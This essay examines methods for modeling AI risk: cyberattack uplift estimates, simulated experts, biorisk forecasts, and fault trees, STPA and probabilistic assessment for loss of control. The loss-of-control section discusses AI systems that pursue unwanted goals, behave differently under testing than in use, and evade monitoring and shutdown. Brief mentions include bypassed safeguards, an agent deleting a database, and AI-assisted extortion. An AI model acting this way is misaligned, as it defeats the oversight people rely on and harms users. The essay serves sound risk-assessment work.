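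Experts estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming the previous one succeeded. This avoids one of the errors described earlier for attack trees, multiplying separately measured probabilities. But in the model each tactic can only succeed or fail, so getting in counts as a success even if it sets off an alarm that makes every later step harder.

The benchmarks are Cybench, with 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert reads a task and assumes it is the hardest one the attackers' AI can solve. SaferAI ranks Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took, although a tedious task can take hours without being difficult.

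The models compare the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, and with a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks.

### Nine scenarios and nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of difficulty). The experts gave a range and a reason for each estimate, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

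The table gives the estimated change in expected loss from the baseline to the AI of late 2025. Attacker levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Rise |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Rise |
| Denial of service | 3 | Rise |
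| Ransomware, small company | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rise |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rise |
| Espionage | 5 | Fall |

The main cause of the rises varies by scenario. In some, AI mainly brings in more attackers, and in others it mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' explanation was that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure.

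Phishing works by deceiving people, but neither benchmark behind the phishing estimate tests deception. The simulated experts reasonably cited AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather facts about victims, but a Cybench score is a poor indicator of that ability. A new model could be much more persuasive without solving any more benchmark tasks, and the phishing estimate would stay the same.

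### How a narrower range can lower the estimate

It would be surprising if giving spies and ransomware gangs a useful tool reduced the damage they do. The simulated experts' reason was that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they conceded that the most capable attackers could avoid most of these problems.

The rest of the fall comes from the shape of the estimates. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very large values. The simulated experts received those ranges but often produced narrower, more symmetrical ones.

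The effect can be large. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, which gives an average of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract more attackers raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 8 to 16. The average then falls to 12, about half the baseline, even though the expert predicted an increase.

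Smaller errors of this kind also multiply. If each of the four factors is 10% too low, the expected loss is 34% too low. The same distortion may affect the seven scenarios where the estimated loss rose, but nobody would notice it there because the result looks sensible. A simple safeguard would be to ask each expert how much AI multiplies the baseline, then apply that multiplier to the whole baseline range.

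### Agreement between people and simulated experts

Only the ransomware scenario for small companies has both human and simulated expert estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large, and the estimates of total uplift did differ more than tenfold in places.

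*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) traced part of one such gap to the wording of a question. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's models.) Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the simulated experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five experts in each panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

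Researchers can read simulated experts' reasoning, correct a question and run the study again the same day, whereas SaferAI's process takes weeks or months with human experts.

Close agreement still doesn't show that either group is right. Lorenz and Fritz also reanalyzed an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would develop working malware. The panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same five tasks. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, but it isn't known whether the first panel was the accurate one.

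SaferAI used one model to simulate all five of its experts, so their opinions are not independent and its panels probably understate the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz found that different characters played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts received a summary of one another's views, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models hardly changed, at 4.4.

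Lorenz and Fritz tested calibration on benchmark scores, where the true answers are known. They hid one AI system's score and had simulated experts predict it from the others. The best guesses of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were good, with average errors of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. But the experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. SaferAI's averages depend on the width of the ranges, so good best guesses aren't enough to make those averages reliable.

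The human experts' estimates also call for caution. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. The experts disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, so the estimates for the most powerful AI are the least certain.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and suggests using the models for comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. But the comparisons aren't reliable yet either, because eight of the nine scenarios have only simulated estimates, whose errors could differ between scenarios. In two scenarios, even the direction of the change is doubtful. The models are more dependable for finding where people disagree. If two experts accept the same chance of success but expect very different numbers of attackers, they know to look for evidence about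 the number of attackers.

### Networks that include defenses

SaferAI's models leave out how defenders respond. If AI makes phishing emails more convincing but also makes filters better, the models include only the first change.

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks that include both. Their example estimates the chance that an employee opens a malicious email, given conditions such as how well the AI writes and how good the company's email filter is. The network could then give the probability that phishing risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and a regulator or developer could decide in advance what to do at each level.

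Two results from one study show why defenses matter. Fully automated, personalized phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as human experts achieved, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. If a filter stopped that share of the personalized emails, only about 1.5% of those sent would lead to a click. If half of companies had the filter, the figure would be about 28%. AI could therefore make phishing more than twice as effective as it was before, or much less effective, depending on how many companies use the filter and whether attackers learn to get past it.

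Like Jackson and colleagues, SaferAI draws its models as Bayesian networks, but it simplifies them to calculate only the expected loss. The simplified networks can't be used to infer which step of a successful attack AI probably helped with. Jackson and colleagues' networks are meant to allow this inference and to show which defense would reduce the risk most.

That flexibility requires far more information. If a condition depends on five others with four possible states each, there are 1,024 combinations, and someone must supply probabilities for each one. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modeling an arms race, in which each side keeps reacting to the other. Jackson and colleagues present an illustrative network rather than a finished model with estimates. They suggest checking whether a finished model would have predicted later attacks from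 the evidence available beforehand. SaferAI's models should be tested the same way.

### Who can use the model

SaferAI also assumes that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have altered a model with downloadable weights. Its results are therefore the same for a model open to everyone and one that only selected companies can use.

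Anterola and colleagues add the missing deployment context with a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into automated tools.

If public access to a model would add $2 billion a year to expected losses, illustrative multipliers of 0.05 for access limited to selected companies and 3 for downloadable weights would give $100 million and $6 billion a year. The ranking of release options may be right even if the $2 billion is wrong, because that number cancels out when the options are compared. But the multipliers are guesses, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their model has the weakest evidence.

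Their figures for total cybercrime show how hard such a model would be to check. They cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could detect an extra $1 billion, a rise of 0.2%, in a total that uncertain. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to disprove than words such as "significant," and that researchers would notice if damage didn't rise tenfold as predicted. But this works only where the records are good. A tenfold rise in a crime that costs $5 billion a year would add $45 billion, which is well within the uncertainty about the worldwide total.

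Expected yearly losses also don't fit SB 53's definition, which concerns damage from a single incident. An extra $1 billion in expected yearly losses could come from 20,000 frauds that cost $50,000 each, none of them catastrophic under the law, or from a one-in-ten chance each year of a $10 billion attack on a power grid. To tell these apart, a model must estimate the chance of very large losses separately. SaferAI lists this among the improvements its method needs.

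### The models against tests and real attacks

The AI that SaferAI calls "current" is now more than a year old. For sabotage of a large infrastructure site, the simulated experts based their estimates on the view that AI couldn't yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, so the estimate is out of date if a newer model can. A cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, can test this more directly than a set of separate tasks. Anterola and colleagues take their evidence of AI capability from a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and consider it the best public stand-in for the abilities that developers' thresholds describe.

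Such tests are directly relevant to capability thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction. If a model took over a hardened range without human help, its developer would have a strong reason to consider that rating.

Success on a cyber range is weaker evidence about the chance that a real attack succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum warns that ranges may not reflect real-world conditions because nobody is defending the simulated network. A company with a security team watching its network could resist an attack much better.

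The cost of an attempt may matter as much as the success rate. If an attempt cost the attacker $200 in computing and only one in 100 worked against real companies, a successful attack would cost an average of $20,000, far less than the $550,000 that paying victims hand over in the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit the number of attempts. Cheap attempts wouldn't remove those limits, but they would ease the shortage of skilled labor, which is another limit.

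Real attacks conflict with some of the estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe two campaigns from 2025 that Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against technology companies and government agencies.

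The second campaign is hard to reconcile with the model's estimate that AI reduced losses from espionage, because a state group would probably not have given AI most of the work if it had found that AI hindered it more than it helped. The campaign doesn't disprove the estimate, since a state group might use AI heavily and still steal no more than before. The first campaign suggests that AI can considerably raise the number of attempts per attacker, at least for amateurs.

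Two campaigns are too few to estimate an attack rate. Anthropic could investigate them because it can see some of its customers' activity, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with a developer. Attack counts alone can't show how much of an increase is due to AI. An industry group recorded about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier, but those five years began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

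### What a saturated benchmark can still do

The best models' scores on Cybench rose quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores no longer show which model is better.

In SaferAI's models, all AIs that solve every task get the same expected loss, even if only some of them could take over a hardened network. The estimate for the top level is therefore a minimum, because it describes an AI that can just manage the hardest task, and a real AI may be far more capable.

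A saturated benchmark is still useful for weaker models. Once a model with downloadable weights solves every task, attackers everywhere have at least that much ability, and no developer can cut them off. A low score is less informative, because the tester may have given the model poor tools or too little time.

For the strongest models, SaferAI would need a harder indicator and new expert estimates. Simulated experts could supply these estimates quickly, but they are weakest at making them for models stronger than those they have seen. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests on another benchmark, CyberGym, their errors were largest when the hidden system was better than every system they had seen.

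The cost of taking over a defended network would be a better indicator than the share of tasks solved. It would not saturate, because the cost can keep falling as models improve, and it directly affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. To measure it, testers would have to add defenders to their cyber ranges, which would also begin to fill the gap in SaferAI's models.

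## Biological misuse and loss of control

SaferAI could start its cyberattack models from records of real attacks. Nobody has such records for an AI-assisted epidemic or for an AI system that people can't stop, because neither has happened. Analysts can still break each risk into steps and look for evidence for each. But they can't check the final risk estimate against outcomes, and they have no past cases in which to find steps they left out.

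### A tree for biological misuse

A very general attack tree for biological misuse might look like this, with the evidence for each step in italics:

- **Goal:** a deliberate, AI-assisted biological attack kills more than 100,000 people (AND)
  - Someone decides to attempt it: *expert judgment*
  - They get help from a capable model (OR): *test data*
    - They get past the model's safeguards
    - They use a model that has no safeguards
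  - The help gives them laboratory skills they would otherwise lack: *one randomized trial, with novices*
  - They obtain materials despite suppliers' checks: *expert judgment*
  - The disease spreads widely despite the public health response: *expert judgment*

The test data come from work such as FAR.AI's, which measures how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards but not how many people would try. The tree may also be missing branches. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) distinguishes between the danger added by language models that help with information and planning and the danger added by specialized AI tools for biology. This tree covers only language models. It also leaves out trained scientists, who already have the laboratory skills but might use AI for other tasks.

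In 2024, the same paper called existing studies of the subject "nascent, often speculative in nature," or limited in their methods and transparency. Since then, researchers have compared experts' forecasts about two of the steps with what happened.

### Forecasts that came due

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The table shows the experts' median answers, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

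| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

By these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though this reduction is forecast rather than measured.

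Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than those participants expected. AI had probably also reached another capability in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

The forecasting error is large, but it doesn't prove that experts always predict capabilities too late. The study covered 13 capability scenarios, and a forecast of 2032 can be shown wrong in 2025 only if the capability arrives early. Any forecasts that predicted capabilities too early will take years longer to be shown wrong.

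*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found an error in the opposite direction. It describes a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

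| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. If the groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to five successes without language models and four with them. With so few successes, a modest benefit remains possible, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. The results do rule out the median forecast, because if the true success rate with language models had been 27%, a result this low would have had about a one-in-a-million chance.

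The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant either. The trial's results also don't cover people with laboratory training, and its models are now more than a year old.

Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. The forecasts came from two different panels, so they don't show that any one expert made both errors. But an attack tree multiplies both kinds of estimate, so the errors can cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model has expert-level knowledge and a 50% chance that such a model would make novices competent. The product is 5%. If the true figures are 100% and 5%, the product is still 5%, even though each estimate was off by a factor of 10.

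### What the forecasts say about the total risk

The 2025 study implied that the risk would be about 1.5% a year once AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after AI had reached that level, and the median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the 2025 study's baseline. Their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader because it also counted $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. The two panels had different members, but the comparison is a reason not to treat such conditional forecasts as warnings.

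The median also doesn't show how widely the Parry and colleagues panel disagreed. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. As with forecasts of major breaches, ten years without an incident would do little to show which estimates are more accurate.

Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and Cooke's expert panels showed that agreement is a poor sign of accuracy.

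The forecasters did not treat laboratory skill as the only obstacle. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the novices' success rate would therefore roughly double the risk. This is consistent with the tree if some of those who could cause an outbreak already have the skill, or if an outbreak could start in some other way. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which the tree leaves out because they have no attacker. The 0.3% is therefore not an estimate of misuse alone, and nobody can put it at the top of the tree and work backward.

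A developer could still use the trial's result for the one step it measured. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to cover every step. According to Touzet and colleagues, it combines historical studies, expert judgment and forecasts to turn capability test results into a probability of attack and an estimate of the damage.

### Why an attacker model fits loss of control poorly

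Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, but here the possible adversary is the system itself, and its developers may not know what goal it has, or whether it has one in any useful sense. The system also starts inside the trust boundary, because its owner has already given it tools, data and permissions.

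A fault tree is a better starting point because it begins with the harm and works back to the failures that would allow it, whether or not anyone intends them:

- **Top event:** an AI system does serious harm and people fail to stop it (AND)
  - The system pursues a goal that nobody wants it to have: *mostly expert judgment*
  - It has the abilities and access to do serious harm: *test data on abilities, and records of permissions*
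  - The safeguards fail (AND)
    - Tests before release miss the problem: *expert judgment*
    - Monitoring misses the harmful actions: *test data, if the system behaves the same way in use*
    - People shut the system down too late or not at all: *expert judgment, though drills could supply data*

This tree also leaves out the harm that several AI systems, each safe alone, could do together, and the serious damage an agent can do by mistake, as Replit's did when it deleted a customer's database. Touzet and colleagues describe a much fuller fault tree of the ways artificial superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. Barrett and Baum published that tree in 2017 but did not put numbers on it.

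Probabilities are hard to estimate because the model can affect the evidence. Many test runs without misbehavior normally show that misbehavior is rare, but not if the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently in each. In that case, more test runs of the same kind wouldn't help. The safeguards may not be independent either, since a model that can get around one may be able to get around the others.

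In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) contrast neural networks with ordinary engineered systems. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates, and a new release or further training can change how it makes decisions. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

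### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, doesn't require failure rates. It treats safety as a matter of control, and looks for ways in which people and machines could give each other the wrong commands or act on the wrong information. An analyst using STPA:

1. lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them;
2. draws who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back;
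3. considers how each command could be unsafe if someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time;
4. works out why each of those things might happen.

Suppose the security team can pause the email agent in deployment B. The team might fail to pause it during a leak, pause it halfway through an urgent task, pause it after the mail has gone out, or restart it before fixing the cause. A late pause could happen because the alarm arrives by email in a mailbox the agent manages, and the agent files it as routine. Every part would have worked as designed, so a fault tree made up of broken components would probably not include this case.

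Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) for this situation. Mylius found technical and organizational causes of harm that the sketch had not covered. For example, a security team might lack the authority to shut the agent down when managers want the work finished.

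This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from one analyst's work on one hypothetical system, and the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. A fairer test would resemble the STRIDE experiments, with several teams using different methods to analyze the same AI system in the same time.

Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot was about the reliability of ordinary online services, and the claim about prevented incidents is a judgment made in hindsight. STPA can help set priorities by linking each unsafe command to the losses it might cause, but it doesn't estimate how likely those losses are.

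### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment does estimate likelihood. Engineers developed it for spacecraft and nuclear plants, where disasters were few but there were good records of how often pumps and valves failed. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI by having assessors go through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each entry, assessors consider harm both from what the system does too well and from what it does badly. They then trace each path between the system and the harm in both directions.

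In a simple case, the probability is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

With values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, the result is one in 10,000. Assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands, most of them spanning a factor of ten or more, so they don't have to defend that exact figure. They also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

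Wide bands show the uncertainty more clearly, but errors in the separate steps still multiply. The method also leans toward caution by using the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, and by giving each group of scenarios the level of its worst member. Under the second rule, a system with 20 separate one-in-1,000 paths to the same harm can get the same headline level as a system with one, although its total risk is nearly 20 times as high. A second table shows how many scenarios fall into each band, so readers should look at both tables.

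Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the method, and Wisakanto and colleagues turned it into a spreadsheet, which was still an early version when users first tested it. Reviews and user tests can show that assessors understand the steps, but not that their estimates are right. The reviewers suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they start. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart and that the results may not be perfectly reproducible.

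### The dispute over numbers

Touzet and colleagues give several reasons to quantify anyway. With numbers, decision-makers can compare scenarios, see which step AI makes most dangerous, and know how confident researchers are in each estimate. Researchers can also check each number against new evidence, as the laboratory trial let them do with forecasts about novices.

Developers have given outsiders few numbers to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 companies and found that none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal paths to harm.

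Critics reply that numbers for unprecedented events look more exact than they are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. The study asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI experts and collected 3,220 valid answers. An average of that many answers can be a very precise summary of them, but there is no outcome to compare it with, and the models may all be repeating the same human writing.

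Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the exact probability matters less for global catastrophes, because even a very small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. This is a good reason to study such a risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it. If an event would kill ten million people and its yearly probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000, the expected toll is between ten and 10,000 deaths a year. The same safeguard could be well worth its cost at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

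### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Touzet and colleagues take a middle position. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program for submarines is stricter. It requires measurements and test results for certification and doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. Navy engineers may still use probabilities to study new technology that has no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

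The nuclear industry shows why fixed requirements aren't enough either. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors. Tests against a short list of standard accidents were poor at predicting such chains, and probabilistic methods, which trace thousands of possible sequences, were better suited to them.

Touzet and colleagues propose firm guarantees against AI outcomes so severe that their probability "must be zero," and probabilities for everything else. That goes further than SUBSAFE, which aims for "maximum reasonable assurance." Such guarantees are impossible at present, as they largely concede, because a model may find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can list all the credible accidents for a general-purpose model or directly test for a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven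 safe.

In the meantime, engineers can guarantee some things about the system around a model. If deployment A has no way to send anything out, an attacker can't use it to email a stolen file, whatever the model does. Engineers can check that a connection is missing far more easily than they can check a model's goals. But such a guarantee covers only the routes they have thought of, and users lose whatever the connection would have let them do.

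### Where specialists agree on validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. Several contributors had built the methods under discussion, so the report's support for more modeling is not independent evidence for those methods.

Participants broadly agreed that ordinary benchmarks are not enough, that tests should match particular risk scenarios, and that the field needs several models rather than one. If two models give very different totals but rank three safeguards in the same order, a decision-maker may still be able to choose among them. The matching rankings mean less if both models rely on the same experts or leave out the same branch.

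Participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model can capture more of the dependencies between steps, but it also requires more guesses. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Some participants doubted that the available data could justify the extra complexity.

They also did not settle who should supply the estimates. Some thought good generalist forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, while others doubted this for highly technical ones. The laboratory trial gives the generalists some support on one such question. Using language models as simulated experts was more contentious, partly because the models would help assess the danger of systems like themselves.

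The participants did not agree on what would count as adequate validation. One partial approach is to vary each input and see whether the conclusions change. This can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model that passes may still be wrong. Another is to test individual steps with experiments, as Active Site did. That is easier for biological misuse than for loss of control, where the central step depends on whether a system has an unwanted goal that it doesn't show during testing.

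Participants also warned that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover just a few of the many possible scenarios. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. If a model of three scenarios gives one in 1,000, and its inputs are sound, the system already exceeds the limit, and the missing scenarios could only add to the risk. If the model gives one in 100,000, the regulator still doesn't know whether the system is within the limit.
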